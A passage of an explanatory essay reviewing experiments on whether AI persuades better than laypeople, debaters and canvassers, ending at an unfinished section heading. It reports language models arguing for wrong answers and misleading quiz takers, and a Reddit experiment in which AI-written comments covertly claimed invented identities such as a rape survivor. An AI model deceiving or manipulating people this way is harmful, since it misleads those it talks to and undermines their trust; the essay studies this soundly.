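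Human attention limits how much speed and patience can help an AI persuade. Adults read roughly 240 words a minute and many type about 40, so a fast machine can usefully give a reader perhaps six times as much text as a human typist can in the same time. The reader won't keep up with more than that, and patience doesn't help once the reader has left the conversation.

Sixfold is still a large advantage, and some people do have long conversations with chatbots. According to a study by its makers, Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that Microsoft created, averaged 23 turns per session, compared with nine for the average text conversation between people. But its designers built it to make sessions longer, and a long conversation may not change someone's opinions.

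The best evidence for this premise comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' study, in which coached experts tied with an AI held to human speed and length. *Believe Me*, a newsletter article about the study, suggests that the models probably also have advantages other than volume.

### Most human persuaders achieve little

Political campaigns usually have little or no measurable effect on people, and most experiments on political persuasion also find small effects. If human persuasion is this weak, AI can surpass it without having extraordinary power over people.

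These numbers may understate how good humans are at persuasion. People have depended on persuading one another for as long as they have had language, so evolution has probably made them good at it, as it has not for algebra. It might therefore be easier for a machine to outperform mathematicians than salespeople. But evolution shaped listeners as well as speakers, and it shaped both among people who knew one another and met face to face. A stranger typing about pension policy has few of the advantages a speaker would have had in such a group.

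The more serious difficulty is that small effects have two possible explanations. Most persuaders may not be very good, so a better one could have much larger effects, or audiences may be good at resisting persuasion, in which case AI will soon meet the same resistance.

The philosopher Robin McKenna, in *Sophistry on steroids?* (2025), finds it far from obvious that AI will ever be much more persuasive than humans, because there may be limits on how persuadable people are. McKenna draws on *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), in which the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much less gullible than many suppose. On this view, people evolved to watch for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy or does not have their interests at heart. This vigilance would explain why advertising and propaganda usually have little effect on attitudes, even though liars sometimes succeed. McKenna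 worries more that a few powerful actors could use AI to dominate the supply of arguments from which people draw.

But a better argument should still move vigilant people further, because they check its quality. A model that supplies more relevant evidence than a human can might therefore persuade them honestly. It might also persuade them dishonestly, because a chatbot's text lacks some of the signs of dishonesty that people look for, such as a nervous manner or an obvious personal motive.

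The experiments that McKenna surveyed used models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4 and mostly found AI about as persuasive as people, as one would expect if both had reached a ceiling. Hackenburg and colleagues later found that AI could out-persuade experts, which makes a ceiling at the human level unlikely, at least for text conversations. There could still be a ceiling slightly above that level. In that case, Altman's forecast could come true by the expert standard even though no AI could convince almost anyone of almost anything.

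Altman seems to doubt that there is a limit to persuasion. He said on Conversations with Tyler that someone had once warned him never to think he was immune to propaganda: "They just haven't found the right thing for you yet." This is a sensible warning against complacency, but it can't be refuted as a theory of persuasion, because however often people resist, one can always answer that the right message hasn't been found yet.

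### Persuasion that nobody intended

The four premises describe a model that someone deliberately uses to persuade people. In the same 2025 interview, Altman was more worried about the slower of his two scenarios, in which nobody intends the persuasion. He said that most people who think about AI safety fear either a bad person using AI to do harm or an AI taking over the world on purpose. He found it "much scarier and more interesting" that AI models might "accidentally take over the world" by learning from their users while their users learn from them. He distinguished this from chatbots encouraging people's delusions, which he called very rare but real.

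Altman did not explain what would push everyone in one direction, but training on user approval could. If users reward answers that leave them feeling certain, a model may learn to make people feel certain, whether or not they have good reason to be.

There are small precedents for unintended persuasion. Burtell and Woodside recount how Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check in 2022 whether its language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. His conversations with it convinced him that LaMDA was sentient, which Google had not intended. This is one case, and most people who chat with a language model do not conclude that it is sentient. Burtell and Woodside also describe a worry that recommender systems might learn to change people's preferences, because extreme preferences are easier to predict. Researchers at Berkeley found that such a system could shift simulated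 users' preferences away from what they would otherwise have become, but it is unclear whether this happens with real users.

Accidental persuasion would support Altman's claim that persuasion would come before general intelligence, since a model far short of general intelligence could do it without planning to or understanding the outcome. It is weak support for his claim that AI would be superhuman at persuasion, because the influence would come mostly from the number of people using the model. It would also be hard to detect, because researchers cannot randomly assign people to a world without ChatGPT, which Altman said about a tenth of the world's population was using each week.

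### Testing the premises

The forecast depends on some premises more than others. If an AI limited to human speed and message length kept its whole lead over people, the premise about speed and patience would be wrong, but Altman could still be right because the AI would be better at arguing. The forecast would fail if human experts already persuade audiences as much as is possible.

| Premise | Observation that would confirm it | Observation that would refute it |
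|---|---|---|
| Conversation takes language and knowledge, not long independent work | Models that cannot manage a long project alone out-persuade experts in conversation | Models become more persuasive only as they get better at long projects |
| Training supplies examples and rewards | A model that trains on people's attitude changes persuades new people on new subjects better than before | Such training helps against simulated listeners but makes no difference with people |
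| Speed, breadth, patience, low cost and many copies help without deeper insight | The AI's lead shrinks or disappears when it has to write at human speed and length and stop when a human would | The AI keeps its whole lead under those limits |
| Human persuaders set a low mark | AI moves the same audiences clearly further than the best human experts do | Average effects level off at what good human persuaders achieve, however capable the model |

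## AI against ordinary people

Beating the average layperson is the easiest of the four standards for superhuman persuasion, and before 2024 there was little evidence that AI met it. The evidence has improved since then, but the result still depends on the model and on the humans' incentive to persuade.

### Debates in front of an audience

IBM began work in 2012 on Project Debater, a program meant to debate a human champion live. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes four main parts, rather than a single language model like today's chatbots. The first searched about 400 million newspaper articles for claims and evidence. The second stored general arguments that people had written or edited, for example that banning a product creates a black market. The third compared the opponent's speech with a list of points the opponent was expected to make, and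 the fourth used a template to arrange the chosen material into a speech.

In February 2019 Project Debater argued in public for subsidising preschool, against Harish Natarajan, who had reached the final of the world university championships. The audience voted before and after, and whoever gained more votes won. A press release on Nature Asia credits the human debaters with winning. But Slonim and colleagues point out that the vote is a poor measure, because 79% of the audience already favoured subsidies before the debate and only 13% opposed them. If each speaker had won over a tenth of the people not yet on their side, Project Debater would have gained about 2 people in every 100 and Natarajan almost 9, even though they had persuaded equally well.

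The team therefore also asked online raters to score speeches on 78 motions without knowing who wrote them. Project Debater's opening speeches scored slightly but significantly lower than those of expert debaters. Slonim told Scientific American, in *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, that the system was "still somewhat inferior on average" to the experts.

A general-purpose language model has since performed about as well as experienced debaters. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) held 100 Oxford-style debates between 20 such debaters and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024. Five raters judged each debate without knowing which debater was the AI. Llama won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth out of 21 on average score. It generally scored higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but not on evidence,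 originality or convincingness.

Winning a debate is different from changing a mind. A rater can think that the speaker for lower taxes argued better and still want higher taxes, or find both speakers poor but learn a fact that changes her view. Belluzzo and colleagues asked raters for their own positions before and after the debate, and found that raters tended to shift toward whichever side they had named as the winner, whether that was Llama or a person. It is unclear whether judging a speaker the winner causes the shift or the reverse, because a rater who has just been persuaded by a speaker may well name that speaker the winner. Competitive debaters also try to persuade an audience rather than each other, whereas a chatbot in a private conversation tries to persuade the person it is talking to.

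### From parity to a first advantage

*Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) pooled 121 randomised experiments on persuasion with 53,977 participants. On average, AI was as persuasive as humans. It did worse at changing what people intended to do, and about equally well at changing their perceptions, attitudes and behaviour.

The body of evidence is large, but much of it concerns systems unlike today's chatbots. A summary by CityU, Huang's university in Hong Kong, says the analysis covered AI such as smart speakers, robot journalists, fact-checkers, recommendation systems and AI doctors. In one-way communication AI changed behaviour more than humans did, but this advantage disappeared when people could respond. CityU suggests that people may expect accuracy and objectivity simply because they see the source as a machine. If so, some of the experiments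 measured what people think of machines more than how persuasive the machines' arguments were. The analysis also came out nine months after ChatGPT, too early to include many experiments with such models.

Researchers in Switzerland then tested GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, in live conversation. Their working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), reported a first result from 820 participants. The published version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), has 900 participants, all in the United States.

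Each participant rated their agreement with a proposition, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Software then randomly assigned the participant a side to argue and an opponent, either GPT-4 or another participant. After a ten-minute debate with an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion, the participant rated the proposition again. In half of the debates, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use this information to make its arguments more persuasive. They ran 600 debates, 150 for each of the four kinds of opponent.

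The table compares the other three kinds of opponent with a human who had no personal data. It shows the change in the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

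Only the first row differs clearly from zero. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30 in 100 people agreed with their opponent after debating a human, the odds would be 30/70, or 0.43. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 0.78, or about 44 in 100 people. In this invented example, 14 more people in every 100 would agree with GPT-4 than with a human opponent.

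Salvi and colleagues also express the result by saying that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time when the two were not equally persuasive. This is the same finding in another form:

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644

If someone who debated GPT-4 were compared with someone who debated a human, the person who debated GPT-4 would end up agreeing more with their opponent in about 64% of pairs, excluding ties (confidence interval about 56% to 72%). Ties are probably common on a five-point scale. If GPT-4 and humans were equally persuasive, the figure would be 50%. The 64% figure doesn't mean that GPT-4 changed 64% of minds or won 64% of its debates. In a simpler analysis, participants who faced GPT-4 with personal data moved 0.36 points further toward their opponent than those who faced a human, equivalent to 9 points on a 0–100 scale.

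The human debaters were also very unpersuasive. In every group except the one that faced GPT-4 with personal data, participants on average moved away from their opponent's position and toward the side they had been told to argue. Perhaps they persuaded themselves by spending ten minutes thinking of arguments for it. The human debaters were paid about $3 whether or not they persuaded anyone, and they often had to defend a position they didn't hold. Having to do so may not have mattered much, because GPT-4 with personal data was still more persuasive than people who believed what they were arguing. But that comparison used few debates, and its interval runs from +6% to +367%.

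GPT-4 won with shorter texts than the humans wrote. The researchers had told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage. This counts against the idea that machines persuade better only because they produce more text. GPT-4 also didn't depend on passing for a person, since about three quarters of its opponents correctly identified it as an AI.

Salvi and colleagues originally claimed that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal data than without it. They withdrew this claim in their *Author Correction* (September 2026) because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is 48.7% higher odds with personal data, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the difference could be due to chance. The experiment still shows that GPT-4 with personal data beat ordinary people in these debates, but not that it won because of the data. Later, larger tests of personalisation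 provide better evidence.

### Paying people to persuade

People may persuade better when they have a reason to try. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, therefore paid human persuaders for success. (The paper first appeared with Philipp Schoenegger as first author and under a different title, so other writers often cite it as Schoenegger et al.)

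In the main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions about trivia, common illusions and future events. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted about each question with either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of 354 human persuaders. For each question, persuaders were randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the assigned answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI and that the advice might not be helpful.

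The table shows how often quiz takers chose the answer that the persuader argued for.

| Persuader argues for | Claude | Paid humans | Claude's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| either answer (all questions) | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 pp (4.7 to 10.6) |
| the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 pp (0.8 to 6.1) |
| the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 pp (5.9 to 14.8) |

These percentages include many quiz takers who would have chosen the same answer without any persuasion. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. When Claude argued for the right answer, accuracy rose by 12.2 percentage points, compared with 7.8 points for the humans. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell by 15.1 points, again compared with 7.8 points for the humans. Claude was about one and a half times as effective as the humans at helping people and almost twice as effective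 at misleading them.

Relative to how far accuracy could move in each direction, Claude was more effective when it argued for the truth than when it argued for falsehoods, though the advantage was smaller than one might hope. People who took the quiz alone got about 30% of the questions wrong, so a truthful persuader could raise accuracy by at most about 30 percentage points, while a deceptive one could lower it by up to about 70. Claude achieved about 41% of the possible increase when it argued for the truth and about 22% of the possible decrease when it argued for falsehoods.

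A second experiment used DeepSeek v3, a model from a Chinese company, and included no human persuaders. Liu and colleagues compared it with the humans from the first experiment, on the question types used in both. DeepSeek did not differ significantly from them overall (62.6% against 59.3%), though it was better at pushing wrong answers. This comparison is weaker than the one with Claude because the researchers had not randomly assigned people between DeepSeek and the human persuaders. Even so, it gives reason not to assume that one model's lead over humans applies to AI in general.

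Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz. On the first question, quiz takers followed Claude about 13 pp more often than they followed humans. They followed Claude about 1 pp less often with each further question but did not follow humans less, so at that rate Claude's lead would be around 4 pp by the tenth. Most of Claude's decline came on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed confident in a right answer that Claude argued against, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Human persuaders had no similar drop. Liu and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, but it suggests that people learn to distrust a machine they have caught being wrong. If so, results from one short conversation may exaggerate what a dishonest chatbot can do over weeks.

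#### Does conviction explain it?

Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude did better partly because it sounded more certain. Claude used more maximisers (words such as "completely" and "totally" that mark the end of a scale) than the humans did, and quiz takers more often followed persuaders who used them. In a mediation analysis, Liu and colleagues multiplied these two relationships to estimate how much of Claude's lead might come from maximisers, and got about 1.5 percentage points. Weaker intensifiers such as "deeply" made no clear difference, and neither did cautious words such as "maybe".

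Maximisers, the confident words, explain at most a small part of Claude's lead over the humans, less than a fifth of about 8 percentage points. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while the humans wrote 14. When the researchers analysed all the features together, they attributed about 4.8 points of the lead to length, three times as much as to maximisers, but that estimate is so imprecise that the true value could be zero. DeepSeek used maximisers even more often than Claude and was less persuasive. The researchers also didn't control how certain each persuader sounded, so maximisers may just be common in texts that persuade for some other reason. Testing this would require giving people the same arguments with and without maximisers.

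The length of Claude's messages makes the experiment hard to compare with Salvi's, where GPT-4 wrote less than its human opponents. The two experiments suggest that an AI can be more persuasive than people without writing more, but they don't show how much writing more helps. Liu and colleagues' human persuaders were also laypeople. People may try harder for a bonus, but it doesn't give them the answers to trivia questions or skill in arguing.

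### Why the average is still close to zero

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) pooled studies that directly compared language models with human persuaders. Seven studies met the criteria, including those by Salvi's and Liu's teams. Together they had 17,422 participants and made 12 comparisons.

Because the studies used different scales, Hölbling and colleagues converted every result to a common measure, Hedges' g:

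g ≈ (AI average − human average) / standard deviation

with a small correction for the size of the sample. The pooled result was g = 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 15 pp, this is a lead of 0.3 pp for AI, and the interval runs from about −0.7 to 1.4 pp.

About 76% of the variation between the 12 results was more than chance would be expected to produce, so the near-zero average more likely reflects AI winning in some settings and losing in others than AI and humans being equally persuasive everywhere. To explain the variation, Hölbling and colleagues looked at the AI model, the format (a conversation or a single message) and the topic. None of these made a significant difference alone, but a statistical model that included all three explained 82% of the variation between studies. The table shows how much each difference changed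 AI's result relative to humans.

| Difference between studies | Change in g |
|---|---|
| A single message instead of a conversation | −0.49 |
| Politics instead of health | −0.22 |
| Other topics instead of health | −0.27 |
| Claude 3 models instead of GPT-4 models | −0.24 |
| GPT-3 models instead of GPT-4 models | +0.22 |

The advantage of conversation is plausible, since a model can answer objections only if someone can raise them. But the last row implies that the older and weaker GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models, which is a reason to doubt the whole table. The likely explanation is that the analysis estimates six numbers from only 12 results, and that model, format and topic often changed together. In these studies the GPT-3 models wrote only single messages and the Claude models had only conversations. GPT-4 did both, but its single messages were about health and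 its conversations were about politics, so its results can't separate the effect of format from that of topic. Hölbling and colleagues warn that their statistical model may fit these particular studies too closely.

Their average is also out of date. They stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and five of their 12 comparisons used models from the GPT-3 family. Nearly half of the participants came from one study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on politics. The average is a reasonable summary of the research up to then, but it gives little reason to expect newer models to be only as persuasive as people. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, AI was clearly more persuasive than laypeople.

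### The Reddit experiment

All of these participants knew they were in a study. To see how AI would do with people who didn't know, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum. They did this over about four months, from late 2024 to early 2025. Some comments used only the text of the post. For others, a second model first guessed the poster's age, gender, politics and other traits from their Reddit history.

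On this forum, posters award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. In a draft paper, the researchers claimed that personalised AI comments earned a delta about 18% of the time and generic ones about 17%, so personal information added almost nothing. A third version, trained to imitate the forum's successful comments, earned one about 9% of the time. The human rate was about 3%, which makes the AI comments three to six times as successful.

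If the ratio were accurate, AI's lead would be far larger than in any of the laboratory studies. But the human figure came from ordinary comments on the forum, and the researchers hadn't randomly assigned posters to receive human or AI replies. Many commenters write quickly, reply late or repeat earlier points, so the average comment isn't very persuasive. The posters had also asked for counterarguments, which makes them easier to persuade than most people, and they lose nothing by awarding a delta.

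The AI accounts also lied about who they were, claiming in various comments to be a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Burtell and Woodside had expected a model to be at a disadvantage because it can't speak from experience, but these accounts invented it. This manipulated any readers who gave weight to the stories, and nobody knows how much of the AI's success came from that.

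The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, and its rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The researchers replied that asking for consent would have made the test unrealistic and that they had checked each comment for harm before posting it. That doesn't answer the objection that people who came to discuss painful subjects had no chance to refuse. The university's ethics commission had advised the team beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the lead researcher, Reddit threatened legal action, and the team said it would not publish the paper. The draft therefore never went through peer review, and outsiders have had little chance to check its figures.

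## AI against debaters and professional canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against people who had shown that they could change minds, and gave most of these people money, time or practice to help them win. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 295 human persuaders and six AI models held 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The paper first came out in June 2026. A November 2026 revision narrowed the claim in its title to text-based dialogue and added a follow-up survey.

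### The rules of the contest

The first three experiments were about politics, and the fourth was about giving to charity. In the political experiments, every persuader argued for one of ten positions on UK policy. The debaters had chosen these positions by discussion and vote, looking for ones they could argue well, so the choice should have favoured them if it favoured anyone.

The human persuaders and the AI models were online together for four hours at a time so the software could match participants at random as they arrived. Participants assigned to a human sometimes had to wait, and more of them never got a partner, but the team found that neither problem changed AI's lead. Participants could leave after the second turn, and the chat closed if either side was silent for four minutes. The median political conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes.

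Participants did not know whether their partner was human. The researchers did not ask them to guess, because most took part in several conversations and the question might have affected the later ones. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep anyone from sending text written by a chatbot, and human persuaders could not start typing until their partner's reply had arrived.

The AI models were two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20. In the political experiments, all of them had an information prompt, the instruction that earlier research had found most effective.

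### Who the humans were

The baseline group was 132 survey participants representative of the UK population. They earned £12 an hour, with £10 extra for the best tenth, and had no time to prepare.

Some laypeople may be much more persuasive than average, just as a small group of "superforecasters" consistently beats everyone else in forecasting tournaments. To find such people, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a four-round knockout tournament over three weeks, in which 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations. They invited roughly the top tenth to the main experiment, and 87 took part. These tournament winners earned £24 an hour and competed for prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. For each conversation, they also earned a bonus of £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to AI, so someone half as persuasive as the AI earned an extra £7.50. The average bonus was about £8.

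The 56 elite debaters had competed for almost nine years on average, and all had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four had been world champions and 11 had been continental champions. Hackenburg and colleagues chose debaters because earlier studies had found that fact-filled argument shifts views on policy, and debaters train to marshal facts quickly. The debaters had three weeks' notice, were paid £30 an hour for about eight hours of research, and had about five practice conversations with real participants. They could win the same prizes and bonuses as the tournament winners.

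The third experiment included 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations on the job. They earned £140 an hour, saw the issues a week in advance and competed for the same four prizes. But they had no paid research time, no bonus for each conversation and no practice on the platform.

The table shows how far each group moved participants relative to the control group, and how much further AI moved them.

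| Human persuaders | Conversations | Persuasive effect | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 1,108 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 993 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 1,030 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 975 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp (4.3 to 7.5) |

The AI's effect was about 12.9 percentage points, so the debaters' effect was roughly two thirds as large and the random laypeople's a little over a third as large.

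The experts did better than the random laypeople, the debaters by 3.6 pp and the canvassers by 2.2 pp, so their experience seems to have helped. But the tournament winners did about as well as the canvassers. Talented amateurs may be as good as professionals, or the winners may have learned how to persuade strangers on this website during their 13 or so tournament conversations. If the winners did learn this way, the canvassers could also have scored higher after some practice.

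AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 pp. Its lead was larger among people who initially agreed less with the position it argued for. It was 8.7 pp for someone a quarter of the way up the range of initial agreement and 3.7 pp for someone three quarters of the way up. This may be because people who already agree can't move much further towards the position, whoever they talk to. AI's lead was also slightly larger among people who knew less about the issue.

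AI was also more persuasive than humans who did not rely mainly on facts. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and AI outperformed them by 6.0 percentage points.

### Coaching the debaters

In board games, people have improved by studying programs that beat them. If persuaders can learn from AI in the same way, its lead might shrink. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore invited the debaters back for a second experiment, and 43 returned.

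The debaters first spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read the instructions it had received. They could also reread their own conversations, see how far each one had moved the other person, and check what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Then they argued about the same issues again, for the same prizes and bonuses.

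After coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 pp, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so they may not have improved at all. The coached debaters scored 9.7 pp above the control group, the best result of any human group, but still trailed AI by 4.1 pp (2.5 to 5.7).

Before coaching, the debaters had trailed AI by 6.0 pp. (This is larger than the 4.6 pp in the table because it uses only the AI conversations from the first experiment, where AI did especially well.) The gap shrank by 1.9 pp, but the debaters improved by only 1.0 pp. The rest seems to come from AI doing about 0.9 pp worse in the second experiment, so roughly half of the narrowing probably had nothing to do with coaching.

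Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that training humans does not appear to close the gap. Their experiment supports this only for eight hours of training, which is little time to change habits the debaters had built up over years. Still, more training may not help, because the limit may be physical, as the coached debaters' tie with a slowed-down AI suggests.

### Looking for one human who beat the AI

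Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments, because a few people could be far more persuasive than their group's average. They made 318 estimates for 275 people, since the 43 coached debaters each had one from before coaching and one from after. The highest estimate was 9.9 pp, for a coached debater, compared with AI's average of 13.9 pp in those two experiments.

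This is weaker evidence than it sounds because of how the researchers made the estimates. A debater held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, so a high average could easily be luck. The statistical model allows for this by pulling each person's score toward the average of their group. The share of a person's apparent advantage that survives is

share kept = spread² / (spread² + noise²)

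where the spread is the standard deviation of true skill between persuaders and the noise is the random error in one person's average. The researchers put the spread at 0.7 pp across all the groups. If individual changes in attitude have a standard deviation of 15 pp, the squared noise for 18 conversations is 15² / 18 = 12.5. The share kept is then 0.49 / (0.49 + 12.5), or about 4%. A debater whose conversations went 10 pp better than the group's average would get credit for only 0.4 pp.

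Because individual estimates were pulled so strongly toward the average, hardly anyone could have passed 13.9 pp, however well their conversations went. The claim that no human matched AI therefore depends mostly on the estimate that persuaders differ little in skill. The researchers' model showed no measurable differences between individual debaters before coaching, so they used the 0.7 pp estimate from all groups instead. It would be surprising if world champions and losing semi-finalists were equally persuasive. More likely, debaters differ by a point or two and the experiment had too few conversations per person to detect it.

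Hackenburg and colleagues checked their result by repeating the analysis without pulling the scores toward the average. Three of the 318 scores were then higher than AI's by a statistically significant margin. The researchers point out that chance would produce many more, about 16, but that figure assumes every human is exactly as good as AI. If the humans were all as far behind as the group averages suggest, chance should produce fewer, so one of the three might really be AI's equal.

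### Asking for real money

People may not act on the opinions they report. Earlier research had found that an AI's effect on attitudes can be unrelated to its effect on behaviour, and that information-heavy conversations are less effective at getting people to take political action. The researchers therefore measured donations in the fourth experiment.

The researchers chose Save the Children as the cause, which suited the canvassers because their firm, AppcoUK, had raised £824,297 for it from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen AppcoUK canvassers, again paid £140 an hour, held 1,019 conversations. Claude Opus 4.6, consistently the best model in the political experiments, held 1,528. The researchers prompted it to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves. After a conversation that typically lasted ten minutes, each participant decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to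 the charity.

The canvassers raised giving by 6.6 pp compared with the control group (interval 1.5 to 11.6), or about 7p per person. AI raised it by 21.3 pp (16.6 to 26.0), or about 21p, which was 14.7 pp more than the canvassers (11.3 to 18.1). Most of the difference came from larger gifts rather than more donors. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 pp higher with AI than with the canvassers, and the average gift among those who gave was 12.9p higher.

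Participants also rated their partners on 14 statements about techniques that might encourage giving, such as stirring emotion or getting someone to plan a specific action. They rated AI higher on all 14. They also found it more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than professional fundraisers. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that these ratings describe participants' impressions, not what their partners did. Someone who has just given away 80p may rate the partner who asked for it more favourably.

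AI did particularly well in this experiment, but the result is the easiest of the four to read too much into. AppcoUK's earlier donors had given an average of about £36.50 each, presumably out of their own money, while the participants were giving away part of a £1 bonus they had just received. At £140 an hour, ten minutes of a canvasser's time costs about £23, far more than any participant could give. The setting was therefore very different from real fundraising, and the canvassers may have skills that matter only when people have more to lose.

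### What remained months later

In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people from the political experiments rated their issues again in a follow-up survey. The table compares the effects of the same conversations at both times.

| Persuader | Effect right after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp (0.4 to 3.3) |
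| Humans | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp (−1.1 to 1.9) |

About 85% of AI's effect had faded. The rest was small but detectable, and AI was still 1.5 percentage points more persuasive (0.5 to 2.4) than the humans, whose effect may have disappeared entirely.

Earlier follow-ups of conversations with AI had stopped after one or two months, so even a small effect after this longer period is notable. The result also bears on how AI persuades. Psychologists have found that opinions tend to fade faster when people adopt them without much thought, and long, rapid messages from an AI may leave people little chance to object. If this explained AI's advantage, its effect should have faded faster than the humans' did. Hackenburg and colleagues saw no sign of this, since AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans kept 5%. But the intervals are too wide to show that a larger share of AI's effect lasts, because the humans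 could have kept anything from none to about a quarter of theirs.

The donation effect was no longer detectable about four and a half months after the conversation. Those who had talked to AI gave 1.4p more of their new £1 than those who had talked to a canvasser, with an interval from −2.2p to 5.0p. That range allows for a small lasting difference, but not one close to the original 14.7p.

The team had not preregistered the follow-up, and many people did not return. Based on the number of participants in each experiment, at most about 69% of those in the political conversations came back. People who had talked to AI were as likely to return as those who had talked to humans, and AI's lead remained after the researchers adjusted for the missing people.

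### Would it hold outside the experiment?

Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, called the results "definitive". He is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes Claude, and was writing in June, before anyone knew how much of the effect would fade. "Definitive" is a fair description of the evidence on who won these contests, but less so of the evidence for his headline's claim that AI "can decisively out-persuade humans", because the study covers only some humans in one setting.

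The participants had all signed up for paid surveys, and many came back repeatedly. In the political experiments, they averaged up to about four conversations each. Practice might have made them better at resisting persuasion or more willing to go along with it, but AI also led in people's first sessions, so repetition does not explain the result. AI also led in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not hold for people who would never agree to such a conversation.

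If anything, the evidence suggests that people are easier to persuade when they know they are talking to AI, so participants' not knowing probably doesn't explain why AI did well. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants were led to believe that they came from a person. Those who thought they were talking to AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They saw little point in arguing with something whose opinion they could not change. People may behave differently when AI challenges their politics, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite another study in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

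Many participants may have guessed that they were talking to an AI, since it replied with almost 300 words in under a second. They rated it as more human-like when the researchers slowed it down. If guessing made them argue less, as it did in Tomaino's studies, some of the AI's lead came from how people treat machines rather than from what it wrote.

The persuaders were also strangers to the participants, and a message from a friend or family doctor can be unusually effective. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that AI's lead over strangers may not extend to people the audience already knows and trusts. This seems to me the most important gap, because so much everyday persuasion happens between people who know each other.

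They are more skeptical that humans would win if participants could see or hear them. One study they cite found that video was only slightly more persuasive than text for political messages. In another, adding skilled, non-judgmental listening to video conversations did not make the conversations more persuasive. These results make it less likely that showing a human face would close a gap of 4 to 6 percentage points. But neither study compared a human on video with an AI, and canvassers do much of their work in person. Earlier field experiments found that canvassers could produce lasting changes in attitudes through long conversations.

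The study also had no experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, and the researchers say such groups may do better. Someone who has sold cars for 20 years may be better than a debater at noticing what a particular customer needs to hear.

Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, doubts how much the result matters. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, he writes that five years ago he would have been sceptical that chatbots could beat seasoned campaigners at raising money. He now accepts that they can, "at least in an experimental setting", but thinks the harder problem is getting someone's attention in the first place.

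Stafford called the report "compelling" in *Reasonable People*, his psychology newsletter. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) quotes his two reasons for not panicking. The first is that participants gave the persuader 14 minutes, whereas people elsewhere can decline to listen. The second is that he thinks it is good news for human reasonableness if facts persuade people, because evidence then limits what anyone can be talked into. He is right about the setting, but his second reason depends on the facts being true, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

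### Was it a fair contest?

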